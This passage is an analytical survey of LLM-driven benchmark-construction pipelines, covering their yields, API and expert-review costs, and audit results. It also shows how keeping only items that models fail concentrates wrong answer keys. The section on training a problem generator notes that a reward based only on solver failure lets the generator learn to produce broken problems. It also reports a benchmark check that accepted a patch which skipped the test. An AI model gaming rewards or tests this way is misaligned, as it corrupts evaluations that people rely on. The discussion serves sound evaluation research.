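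The 31 cents is a rough figure, because the unit costs come from one run of 20 passages and another of six. It also leaves out the pay of the finance professionals who checked items by hand, at $50 an hour. They rejected one item in a sample of 60. In a separate check of the nine items about when a company records revenue, most of them paired figures that an ordinary reader wouldn't take for total revenue, so some accepted items are weak.

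The benchmark mostly measures how well a solver extracts missing information and then uses it. The financial part is easy, and when the researchers supplied the hidden context, the models they tested scored between 90% and 95%. Without that context, but with the ability to search and ask questions, the best model, Qwen3.5-35B, reached the intended answer on 28.9% of the full set, and GPT-5 reached it on 20.2%. Two finance-literate people, who could ask one yes-or-no question per item, scored 30% on a sample of 50 items.

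### Keeping nine candidates in ten

FLAME is at the other extreme. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) used it in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* to turn five textbooks into three multiple-choice benchmarks, on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. An expert chose the books and organised their 84 usable chapters into a list of topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them.

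For each chapter, Gemini first summarises the definitions, rules and methods, and maps how they depend on each other. It then builds a solution graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and each arrow is a step that uses material from the chapter to reach the next result. Finally, it writes a question whose solution follows the graph.

In an invented example, a project costs $180 and pays $110 after one year and $121 after two, and the discount rate is 10%. One node is the present value of the first payment, $110 / 1.1 = $100, and another is the present value of the second, $121 / 1.1² = $100. The last node adds them and subtracts the cost, giving $20. The question includes only the payments, the cost and the rate, and asks for the net present value. A good wrong option is $30, which comes from discounting the second payment for one year instead of two.

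Gemini writes four answer options for each question, and the fifth is always "None of the above". Islam and colleagues first tried easy and medium questions too, but these mostly tested simple recall and barely distinguished between the models. They kept only the "hard" setting, which has four kinds of task: applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Each draft question then goes through seven stages.

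1. Gemini looks for undefined symbols and missing information, and fills the gaps.
2. Claude checks every step of the solution, whether the answer follows from it, and whether the other options are wrong. The pipeline repairs any faults.
3. Gemini cuts unnecessary words.
4. Gemini removes phrases that refer to the textbook, such as "according to the chapter".
5. Gemini checks that the question is clear, complete and free of contradictions.
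6. Claude accepts or rejects the finished question, after checking its format, its options, the kind of reasoning it needs and its compliance with the instructions.
7. If Claude rejects it, Gemini repairs it using Claude's comments and sends it back to stage 1. After three retries, the pipeline discards it.

At the end, a program compares the accepted questions from each chapter and removes near-duplicates.

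| Benchmark | Drafts | Passed first time | Passed after repair | Discarded | Duplicates | Accepted | Yield | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 220 | 208 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 199 | 90.5% | $48.67 |
| Corporate finance | 800 | 772 | 18 | 1 | 104 | 685 | 85.6% | $181.96 |
| Machine learning | 1,060 | 910 | 93 | 7 | 33 | 970 | 91.5% | $284.13 |
| All | 2,080 | 1,890 | 116 | 8 | 151 | 1,854 | 89.1% | $514.76 |

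An accepted item cost 24 cents in personal finance, 27 in corporate finance and 29 in machine learning. Gemini and Claude each made up about half of the cost, even though Gemini processed four times as many tokens.

The counts don't account for 66 drafts. Claude's verification logs cover 2,014 candidates, the same number that passed or ran out of retries, so the 66 probably dropped out before the final check.

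Claude's final check permanently removed eight candidates, all "creating" questions, and the search for duplicates removed 151. Corporate finance lost the most, about 13% of the questions that had passed, compared with 7% in personal finance and 3% in machine learning. The pipeline seems to have written about 40 drafts per chapter for corporate finance and 20 for the others. A chapter can supply a limited number of different questions, so drafting more from the same chapter lowers the yield and raises the cost per accepted item.

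"Passed first time" is a generous description of the 1,890 questions, because by the final check Gemini has revised each question and Claude has already examined its solution and had any faults repaired. In the final check, Claude follows instructions to check the solution it receives instead of solving the question independently, which makes it more likely to accept a plausible mistake.

### What the experts found

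Two experts, one with a doctorate in machine learning and the other a doctoral student in finance, solved samples of the questions and compared their answers with the key. Some questions came from a random sample. The rest were questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had answered differently from the key, since a strong model's disagreement can mean the key is wrong.

| Benchmark | Wrong keys in random sample | Wrong keys among questions a strong model missed |
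|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

All three errors in the random sample for machine learning involved a missing or misused constant or scaling factor, which a checker can easily overlook when the rest of the solution makes sense.

These are good results for questions that nobody had checked by hand before. But the samples with no errors were small, so the true error rates could be well above zero. If 10% of the personal-finance keys were wrong, a random sample of 22 would contain no errors about one time in ten. The samples of questions that strong models missed are more reassuring, because only two of the 88 had a wrong key, so most of those models' failures were real.

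The experts spent 118 hours checking 290 problems, or about 24 minutes each. Islam and colleagues don't say what the experts were paid, but at the $50 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, checking one problem would cost about $20, roughly 70 times the API cost of generating it. At that rate, the whole audit would cost $5,900, compared with $515 for generating all three benchmarks. Checking every accepted question would take about 750 hours and cost nearly $38,000.

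The audit adds an average of about $3.20 to the cost of each of the 1,854 items. Auditing only a sample is therefore a fairly cheap way to estimate the error rate, but it leaves most of the wrong answer keys in the benchmark. Among the machine learning items, a 3% error rate implies about 29 wrong keys, of which the experts found only four.

### Too easy for its author

The models' scores suggest one reason why so many of FLAME's candidates survived. The table gives the average over the four kinds of task.

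| Model | Machine learning | Corporate finance | Personal finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84% | 69% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 68% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 37% | 35% |

Gemini could solve nearly every problem it had written, although its instructions called for "an extremely challenging" problem that even a strong model might fail. The benchmarks were therefore close to saturated for Gemini when they were made, but they separate small models from large ones well. They also cover their textbooks evenly, which was the team's main aim.

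Gemini's score in machine learning may be too high. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores about 97%. Gemini scored 99%, so it probably repeated some of the mistakes it had made when writing the keys. But the 3% estimate comes from three errors in a sample of 100, so the true error rate could be as low as 1%.

Islam and colleagues define difficulty as the error rate of the best model and report 28% for machine learning, 32% for corporate finance and 50% for personal finance, but Gemini's error rates are 1%, 3% and 6%. The reported difficulties are close to the error rates of Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models, so the calculation may have left out the commercial models.

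### Collecting real cases

A pipeline can also search for existing problems instead of inventing them. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that builds software-engineering benchmarks from a researcher's written specification of what each item should contain, for example a real bug in a Java project with a test that exposes it. Search agents look for suitable cases on GitHub, and construction agents turn each case into an item with a working environment and scripts to run it. The system then reruns the scripts in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, to check that the item doesn't depend on anything left over from its construction.

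Bouzenia and Pradel requested 50 items for each of four tasks. Claude Opus 5 searched for candidates and found 639 cases. Construction agents running a much cheaper model, deepseek-v4-flash, tried 332 of them, built 198 and dropped 134. Of the 198 items built, 196 also passed the final packaging checks. The yield is 60% of the cases tried. Dividing by all 639 would understate it, because the agents stopped once they had 50 items for a task and never tried many of the cases.

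| Task | Tried | Built | Yield | Search cost per item | Building cost per item | Later judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a bug | 106 | 50 | 47% | $0.47 | $0.30 | 47 |
| Reproducing a reported issue | 88 | 50 | 57% | $0.35 | $0.25 | 39 |
| Tuning a compiler | 52 | 50 | 96% | $1.08 | $0.18 | 49 |
| Fixing a code warning | 86 | 48 | 56% | $0.12 | $0.40 | 45 |

The average cost was $0.79 per item, 64% of it for search. Compiler tuning had by far the highest yield but was also the most expensive, at $1.26 per item, because suitable programs were hard to find. Code warnings had a yield of only 56% but cost less, at $0.52 per item. A high yield late in a pipeline may just mean that the builder already spent money selecting candidates at an earlier stage.

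Bouzenia and Pradel then checked each item against its source, the specification and its expected outcome. They found that 180 of the 198 items met every criterion, so each valid item cost about $0.87. Most of the failures were in issue reproduction, where many items came from projects smaller than the specification allowed. Manual inspection of 40 items found three invalid items and six whose combined check command could accept a bad answer. One of these commands accepted a patch that made the software skip the test.

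For comparison, Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, received the same specifications and ran on the same cheap model. It delivered 200 items for $0.07 each, but only 10 met all the criteria. Each valid item therefore cost about $1.40, more than with *BenchMeUp*, and someone would still have to find the 10 among the 200.

A better model raises the yield but doesn't necessarily lower the cost per item. When Claude Opus 5 also built the items for three of the tasks, it succeeded on 40 cases that deepseek-v4-flash had dropped, and took 9 minutes per item instead of 25. Each item then cost about $10.

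### When people make the last cut

In SkillGenBench, human reviewers rejected most of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks. The benchmark, from *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model can write a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that another model then follows, from a code repository or a long document. One task needs a skill for a photo-to-cartoon program that stores colours in an unusual order. Without this detail, a model produces pictures with the colours swapped.

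The pipeline writes a task and its tests, then has a strong model such as GPT-5 attempt the task. If the model passes at least 20% of the time without the source material, or at least 50% of the time with it, the pipeline revises the task. A model then writes a reference skill and improves it using the test results. If the task still can't be solved with that skill, the pipeline treats it as unrealistic or too hard and revises it again.

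Reviewers examined 678 candidates and kept 187, or 27.6%. They wanted clear instructions, moderate difficulty, an objective way to grade the result, tests that covered both ordinary and unusual cases, and no leaked answers. They sent repairable tasks back to the pipeline and discarded the rest. The yield from the original task ideas must be lower, because the automatic checks came before the review.

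The finished benchmark is hard. MiniMax-2.5 carried out every task, using skills written by models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three attempts per task, it solved between about 10% and 21% of the benchmark, depending on the model and method used to write the skills. Many generated skills did not help. The best method averaged 14.4% on repository tasks and 25.0% on document tasks, compared with 13.8% and 23.4% without a skill.

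People had to review 3.6 candidates for every task they kept. If each review took 24 minutes, as in FLAME, and cost $50 an hour, reviewing alone would cost about $70 per accepted task. The actual cost could be higher because a reviewer has to inspect the tests and source material as well as the question.

Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) spent far less on each item in *TimeSeriesExamAgent*. Their system writes questions about time series, such as heart recordings, share prices and weather data. A model writes each question template as a short program that selects data and calculates the answer, so one template can produce many questions, as in *VeRA*. The system runs the program, has a model judge its content, and then gives the questions to weaker and stronger models. It discards a template if the weaker models do better, but keeps it if all the models do badly, so some questions with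 wrong answer keys may survive along with the hard ones.

When a template fails a check, the system returns it to the generator with comments, and drops it if it still fails after a fixed number of attempts. Most accepted templates passed within one or two rounds. A correct template cost about $0.09, and Gwiazda and colleagues drew four or five questions from each, so a question cost about $0.02. All six models they tested averaged below 55%.

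### The figures side by side

| Benchmark | Starting point | Accepted | Yield | API cost per item | Main checks | Human review | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinInteract | 1,127 passages | about 127 | 11.3% | $0.31 | Rules in code; ten attempts without the context | Sample of 60 | 28.9% |
| FLAME, personal finance | 220 drafts | 199 | 90.5% | $0.24 | A second model reads the question and solution | 48 items | 94% |
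| FLAME, corporate finance | 800 drafts | 685 | 85.6% | $0.27 | Same | 127 items | 97% |
| FLAME, machine learning | 1,060 drafts | 970 | 91.5% | $0.29 | Same | 115 items | 99% |
| BenchMeUp | 332 real cases | 198 | 60% | $0.79 | Scripts rerun in a fresh container | 40 items | 42–79% on three tasks |
| SkillGenBench | 678 tasks that passed automatic checks | 187 | 27.6% | — | Attempts with and without the source; reference skill | Every candidate | about 21% |
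| TimeSeriesExamAgent | Question templates | — | — | $0.02 | Running code; model judge; weak and strong models | Optional | below 55% |
| CHASE-QA | 1,000 question-answer pairs | 671 | 67% | $0.15 | A second model judges relevance | Sample of 100 | 63.2% |
| CHASE-CODE | 2,000 drafts | 500 | 25% | $0.30 | Tests; a second model's program | Sample of 100 | 38.2% |
| CHASE-MATH | about 2,300 seeds | 500 | 22% | $0.08 | Two models solve each link | Sample of 100 | 65.4% |
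| BenchEvolver | 88 seeds | 90 | 102% | — | Brute-force program; a second model; target models | Every accepted item | 62.6% after review |

The *BenchMeUp* scores are for the best tool on each task, and the other scores are for the best model. The scores come from different years and test setups, and none of them involves the leading models of late 2026, so a benchmark with a low score in the table may no longer be hard.

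API costs are mostly below a dollar per item. BenchMaker costs half a cent per item, while VeRA spent $11 on each AIME seed before drawing any questions from it. Yields range from 11% to 102% and have no obvious relation to cost. FinInteract and FLAME have yields at opposite ends of the ordinary range but cost nearly the same per item, because FinInteract spends 2 cents on each passage it rejects, while FLAME spends about 25 cents writing and revising every draft.

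### Repair or discard?

When a candidate fails a check, a builder can repair it or start again. Suppose a new draft costs *g*, a check costs *v*, and a new draft passes with probability *p*. Starting again each time costs (*g* + *v*) / *p* per accepted item. If a repair costs *s* and the repaired draft passes with probability *q*, repairing until it passes costs (*s* + *v*) / *q*. Repair is the cheaper choice when

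(*s* + *v*) / *q* < (*g* + *v*) / *p*.

If a draft costs 20 cents, a check costs 10 cents, and one draft in four passes, replacing a failed draft by writing new drafts until one passes costs an average of $1.20. If a repair costs 10 cents and works half the time, repairing the failed draft costs an average of 40 cents, including a check after each repair.

Repair more than doubled the yield in *BenchMeUp*. Of the 198 finished items, 108 had failed at least one rerun in a fresh container, usually because the build relied on something left in the old one. Discarding every item at its first failure would have left at most 90 items from the same 332 cases, a yield of 27% instead of 60%. In FLAME, repair after the final check rescued only 116 of 2,080 drafts, so skipping that repair would have lost few items.

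The danger, as with CHASE-CODE's ten attempts at a test, is that a bad item gets more chances to pass. If a verifier passes an invalid candidate with probability *a*, and each repair leaves the candidate invalid, the probability that it passes at least once in *m* independent checks is

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ.

With *a* = 0.2, a single check passes 20% of invalid candidates, but at least one of four independent checks passes 59% of them. Real judges tend to repeat their verdicts, so the increase would be smaller in practice.

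The risk that a repaired item passes with its fault intact depends on what the check tests. A build that fails in a clean container contains a real fault, and the repair has to remove it before the build can succeed. A model judge may reject an answer because the explanation is unclear, and may then accept the same wrong answer with a better explanation. FLAME allows three retries, and its repair step can rewrite the question, the options or even the correct answer.

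In machine learning, 9% of the questions that passed had needed such a repair, compared with about 2% in each finance benchmark. The three questions with wrong keys in the random sample were also all from machine learning. That could easily be a coincidence, but it is worth checking whether they had been repaired. A cautious builder would record how often each item failed and have a person review the repeatedly repaired ones first.

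### What a high yield can mean

If a verifier accepts almost every candidate, the generator may be very good, the problems may be easy to write correctly, or the verifier may be lenient. The yield alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an audit of the accepted items can, at least roughly.

FLAME probably involves all three. The low error rates in the expert samples show that Gemini usually wrote correct questions, so a lax verifier doesn't fully explain the yield. But the questions were easy for Gemini, and easy questions tend to have correct keys. The final check in machine learning sent back 100 candidates, while the audit suggests that about 29 wrong keys got through. Many of the rejections may have concerned formatting or the kind of reasoning required, so the check may have been worse at catching wrong keys than those numbers suggest.

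SkillGenBench gives a better idea of how much automatic checks can miss. All 678 candidates had passed its tests and difficulty checks, yet human reviewers rejected nearly three-quarters of them. The reviewers judged clarity and test coverage as well as correctness, so a rejected candidate didn't necessarily have a wrong answer key. Still, the 100% yield at the last automatic stage would have been a poor measure of the benchmark's quality. FLAME's yield might also have been lower if its experts had applied the same standards to every question, although they gave high ratings to the wording and wrong options in their samples.

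A low yield isn't evidence of strict checking either. FinInteract rejected most passages because they contained no ambiguity to ask about. In CHASE-CODE, the generator was a small model that often wrote broken code. A builder could halve any pipeline's yield by adding worthless candidates at the start, without improving the accepted items.

### What the price leaves out

Most published costs cover only the API calls that generate and check the items. FLAME's $515 leaves out several kinds of work:

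- **Preparation.** An expert spent a few hours organising the topics, and someone checked the text and formulas extracted from the books.
- **Human review.** The 118 hours of expert time would cost $5,900 at $50 an hour.
- **Failed designs.** The team tried easy and medium questions and abandoned them. CHASE's experiments likewise cost more than three times as much as generating its benchmarks.
- **Model runs.** Testing six commercial models on the finished questions cost another $130.

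*BenchMeUp* needs a written specification for each task. The four in the experiment averaged nearly 1,300 words, and some needed up to six revisions before the system's judges accepted them. The $0.79 also excludes the time spent writing and revising these specifications.

Model runs count as a construction cost when the pipeline uses them to select hard items. Running Claude Opus 4.6 once on all 1,854 FLAME questions cost $57, or about 3 cents each. The model missed about 9% of them, or some 170 questions. Keeping only those would raise the cost per item from 28 cents to $3.30, based on a total of about $570 for generation and the extra run. Having an expert check each answer key would add $20, bringing the cost of a hard question to about $24.

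## What happens when items are kept because models fail them?

A builder could make FLAME harder by keeping only the questions that a strong model missed. Many pipelines end with such a failure screen.

Screening items by whether models fail them lets the builder measure difficulty instead of assuming that the generator produced hard items. A screen would have caught FLAME's easy questions and those of GPT-5's "hardened" olympiad problems that were easier than the originals. It also requires no theory of what makes a problem hard.

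A model can fail an item because the item is hard, because the answer key is wrong, or because the model made a mistake on a problem it usually solves. Selecting items that the model fails keeps all three kinds, and the last two can make up much of the resulting set.

### Wrong keys survive the screen

Let *w* be the share of candidates with a wrong key, and *p* the target model's pass rate on valid items. Assume that the model always "fails" a wrong-key item, because its correct answer doesn't match the key. After one attempt at each candidate, all the wrong-key items survive, but only a share 1 − *p* of the valid ones. Therefore

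wrong-key share after the screen = *w* / [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)].

With 1,000 candidates and *w* = 3%, there are 30 wrong-key items and 970 valid ones.

| Pass rate on valid items | Valid items kept | Wrong-key items kept | Wrong-key share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% |

The generator and verifier are the same in all three rows, and only the target model has improved. So a pipeline that produced a decent benchmark one year can produce a mostly broken one the next, unless its verification improves too. To hold the wrong-key share at 10%, the builder needs a *w* of about 1.1% when the model solves 90% of valid items, and about 0.11%, or one wrong key in 900 candidates, when it solves 99%.

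The assumption that models always fail items with wrong answer keys is pessimistic, because a target model may give the same wrong answer as the key, especially if it wrote the key. If the model matches half of the wrong keys, the shares in the last two rows fall to 13% and 61%.

A faulty grader, like a wrong answer key, can count correct answers as failures. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, reports that its exact-match grader rejected "the entire limb" because the key was "entire_limb". Converting nine such items to multiple choice reduced the apparent reasoning failures on them from 107 to 16, though the listed options may also have made the questions easier.

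Requiring several failures makes the screen stricter. If every valid item has the same pass rate *p* and the attempts are independent, a share (1 − *p*)ᵏ of the valid items remain after *k* attempts. At a pass rate of 50%, four attempts leave about 61 valid items and the 30 with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 6% after one attempt to 33% after four.

Adding models has much the same effect, but it is less predictable because it depends on how much the models' failures overlap. Suppose a builder keeps only the items that two models both fail, and each model solves 90% of valid items. If their failures are independent, about 10 valid items remain and the wrong-key share is 76%. If both models fail exactly the same items, the second removes nothing and the share stays at 24%. Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Keeping items that at least one of the two models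 fails gives a lower wrong-key share (14% if failures are independent), but also an easier benchmark.

### How strong is the effect in practice?

The best measurements come from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and two separate teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) could therefore apply any rule for keeping the images that models fail, then count the wrong labels among the images kept. He used 103 public classifiers, which are programs that assign an image to a class.

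According to the newer relabelling, in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share is 28% among the quarter of the images that a single older classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong. Keeping only the images that 66 classifiers all get wrong leaves 1,892, and 61% of those with a clear verdict have a wrong label. The figure is 69% according to the other relabelling.

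A further 26% of the survivors aren't what a builder wants either, because they have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and a classifier may have named another of those objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no model names a class that is present.

The simple formula would have overestimated the damage. If every wrongly labelled image had survived, the share after the ResNet-50 screen would have been about 44%, not 28%. Guo uses a more general relation:

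wrong-label share of survivors = *w* × *c* / *f*,

where *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive and *f* is the share of all images that survive. His figures imply that roughly 60% of the wrongly labelled images survived one classifier, and only about a fifth survived all 66. Some classifier usually agreed with the wrong label, perhaps because it had learned from training images with similar mistakes. But only about 1.6% of the correctly labelled images survived all 66, so the wrong labels still came to dominate.

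Each time the share of images that survived the screen halved, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The rise was about the same whether the screen was made stricter with more classifiers or with more views of each image. A curve fitted to these screens predicted the results for two other families of classifiers to within 2.4 percentage points on average. It was less accurate for ImageNet-V2, a later set of new images collected in the same way. Among the images that all 66 classifiers missed, it predicted 46% wrong labels, but the true figure was 67%.

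CIFAR-10, a simpler set of small pictures, is closer to a saturated benchmark. The best classifier in the study misses only 0.8% of the images, and 0.8% of the labels are wrong. The strictest screens kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels. These samples are small, but they fit the prediction that when a model is nearly perfect, even a very low rate of label errors leaves many of the kept items mislabeled.

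The same mechanism applies to text benchmarks, but the percentages don't. Photographs often contain several objects, and many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are hard to tell apart, so ImageNet has kinds of label error that an arithmetic answer key doesn't. A text benchmark may start with fewer wrong keys, but its target models may also solve almost all the valid items, which would leave few valid items among those kept.

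Guo's test on questions about pictures is a little closer to text. In VQA v2, ten people answered each question, and Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than five of them gave it. Answers were disputed for 19% of all questions, typically 44% of the questions that any given model failed, and 66% of those that all six models failed. A disputed answer may still be right, but it is a poor standard for grading models.

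Programming benchmarks show a similar concentration of faults. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects, and three experts reviewed each task before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to use the same name. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks in the same way, so the overall error rate is unknown, but the 138 audited tasks would have made a poor "hard" subset.

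Keeping the items that models fail raises the share of defective items less when models also fail many valid ones. In *KLEAR* (2026), an analysis of Korean benchmarks, defective questions caused only 342 of 5,808 wrong responses (6%). Most of the others occurred because models lacked the necessary knowledge or applied it badly.

### Finding bad items from the pattern of failures

If enough models have attempted an item, their results can reveal a wrong answer key. On a hard but valid item, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. If the key is wrong, weak models sometimes match it by mistake, while strong models find the right answer and the grader marks them wrong.

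Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together, from the record of who got what right. In their version, the probability that model *m* matches the key on item *i* is

*P* = *cᵢ* + (*dᵢ* − *cᵢ*) × σ(*aᵢ*(*θₘ* − *bᵢ*)).

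Here *θₘ* is the model's ability, *bᵢ* is the item's difficulty, and *aᵢ* controls how sharply the probability changes with ability. σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, so the probability is close to *cᵢ* for a very weak model and close to *dᵢ* for a very strong one. A valid item should have a *dᵢ* near 1, regardless of its difficulty.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items that behaved normally. They then fitted each item twice, once with *dᵢ* fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compared how well the two curves matched the models' answers. An item is suspicious if the curve with *dᵢ* = 0 fits better, because this means that more able models are less likely to answer it correctly.

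They applied the test to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. About 70% of the items require choosing the best of several responses to a prompt, and the rest are multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science. After they removed ties and items on which every generative model gave the same answer, the test flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164 items.

GPT-5.4 then judged the labels after reading other models' arguments for the labelled answer and for the main alternative. It rated 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or too subjective to have one right answer, compared with 3% of the others. Excluding the subjective ones, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong label. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because GPT-5.4 may share the other strong models' mistakes. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items and agreed with many of the verdicts,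 though they thought GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld the labelled answer when neither answer was clearly better.

In one flagged item, from GSM8K, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key gives 150, but the correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options. The test flagged only 26 of about 6,200 multiple-choice mathematics items. About two-thirds of all flagged items came from RM-Bench, where a very short response is often labeled as better than a detailed one.

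Most of the signal comes from the best models. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the key was almost as accurate, at 91.5% instead of 95% for the top 200, and requires no curve-fitting.

The removed items include all 27 that every generative model failed. Land and Bikel read each one and judged that 22 had a wrong label and five were subjective. In one, the "better" answer to a request for an Indonesian recipe is a one-sentence description of the dish, and the "worse" answer is the full recipe. By these verdicts, a builder who kept only the items that every model failed would have kept nothing usable. The case is extreme because many of these benchmarks' valid items are easy for strong models.

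The test can also flag good items. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and checked, it flagged six of 165. On those six, the weaker models seem to guess while the stronger ones settle on the same plausible wrong option. The models' answers would look the same if the answer key were wrong, so a flag is a reason to review an item, not to delete it.

### Unlucky failures

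The second side effect occurs even when every answer key is correct. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten will still fail it occasionally. If a builder keeps the problem because of one such failure, the model will probably solve it on the next attempt, and the problem will look much easier. This is regression to the mean, which means that results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when repeated, because they were partly due to luck.

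Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidates has 870 easy items with a pass rate of 90%, 100 hard items with a pass rate of 10%, and 30 items with wrong answer keys that the model never matches. The table shows what remains if the builder keeps only items that the model fails every time.

| Failures in a row required | Easy items kept | Hard items kept | Wrong-key items kept | Wrong-key share | Pass rate on a fresh attempt |
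|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 90 | 30 | 14% | 42% |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 30 | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 73 | 30 | 29% | 8% |
| 10 | 0 | 35 | 30 | 46% | 5% |

When items are kept because the model failed them once, its score on those items is 0% by construction, but it scores 42% on a fresh attempt. Requiring the model to fail more attempts removes easy items that it failed by chance, but also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. Beyond the third attempt, the builder mostly discards good hard items.

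A model that fails a problem many times in a row may still be able to solve it. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. It failed 25 of them every time. They then ran the unchanged model again, and it solved seven of the 25, each once in 128 attempts. Zero successes in 128 attempts means only that the pass rate is probably below 2.3%.

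*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-written questions, tried to exclude any that existing models could answer. The models still scored above zero on the remaining questions, partly because their answers vary from run to run. The paper kept the questions they got right and warned that small gains near zero mean little.

Selecting for success has the opposite effect. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) examines whether written instructions help agents. Adding instructions appeared to lower the agent's score by 16.1 points in cases selected because it had done well without them. In trials not used for the selection, the drop was 0.5 points.

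Using one set of attempts to choose the items and a fresh set to measure their difficulty gives an unbiased pass rate for the chosen items, though the items still disadvantage the models used to screen them. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), for example, ran three models ten times on sample items to decide which benchmarks to use, then left those runs out of the main analysis.

Repeated failures by models do not show that the items are valid. Guo gave 66 classifiers eight new views of each image whose label they had all failed to predict, and they predicted the original label only 0.7% of the time. The failures were repeatable, but most of the labels were wrong.

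### Training a generator to produce failures

Screening happens after the generator has written the problems, and it keeps those that models fail. Some researchers also train the generator itself, rewarding it for problems that another model fails. If the reward depends only on failure, a broken problem earns the maximum, and the generator learns to write more broken problems.

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, add a verifier to prevent this. A model called the setter writes a problem *x* and its answer *y*, the verifier checks the pair, and a second model, the solver, attempts the problem ten times. The setter's reward is

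*R* = *V*(*x*, *y*) × (1 − solver's pass rate),

where *V* is 1 if the verifier accepts the pair and 0 if it doesn't. A valid problem that the solver gets right twice in ten attempts earns 0.8, while a broken problem that the verifier catches earns nothing.

The cleanest test uses indefinite integrals, where the solver must find a function with a given derivative. The setter starts with a simple function such as −1/*x* and multiplies it by sin(ln|*x*|). Differentiating the product gives the question:

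∫ [sin(ln|*x*|) − cos(ln|*x*|)] / *x*² d*x*.

Finding the original function from its derivative is hard, but a program can check the answer by differentiating it. This check is almost never wrong, so the setter gains little from a wrong answer.

The setter evidently learned to write valid problems before it learned to write hard ones. At the start of training, only 30.6% of its problems were valid. After 50 steps, 65.2% were valid, but the valid problems had become slightly easier, with the solver's pass rate rising from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, 75.5% were valid and the solver's pass rate on them had fallen to 17.6%. The share of all generated problems that were both valid and hard, with a pass rate of at most 30%, rose from 27.5% at step 50 to 58.5% at step 200.

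Lai and colleagues also trained the solver on the results. Both models started as Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The table shows how many problems from three sets of integrals written by people the solver got right on its first attempt.

| Training | Competition problems | Qualifying problems | Textbook and online problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
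| R-Zero, best of three rounds | 31.9% | 62.8% | 52.9% |
| With the verifier, after three rounds | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% |

R-Zero, an earlier method, has no separate verifier and uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key. The comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because Lai and colleagues also gave their setter seed problems and worked demonstrations, and the methods used different amounts of compute.

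Other studies of R-Zero support their diagnosis, however. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's answer keys falls from 79% to 63% during training. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge samples from five rounds of R-Zero and found a growing share of invalid questions. R-Zero keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree. This filter raised the invalid share further because it removes the questions with the most agreement, many of which are valid. In one training set of 1,273 questions, 507 were invalid.

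No program can check every problem in general mathematics, so Lai and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek V3.2, as the verifier during the setter's training. The solver's overall score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, but ordinary reinforcement learning had already reached 67.6%. The generated problems therefore improved the score much less than they did for integrals.

A model verifier can miss that a valid problem is easier than its seed, as one published example shows. The seed gives two equations about the angles of a triangle and asks for tan((*A* − *B*)/2) × tan(*C*/2). The supposedly harder version adds the condition *a*/13 = *b*/15 for two of the sides. By a standard identity, the requested quantity equals (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), so the new condition alone gives −1/14 and the solver can ignore both equations. Lai and colleagues list the problem as a challenge because the base model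 failed every sampled attempt, which is surprising enough that someone should check the answer key.

### What a builder can do about it

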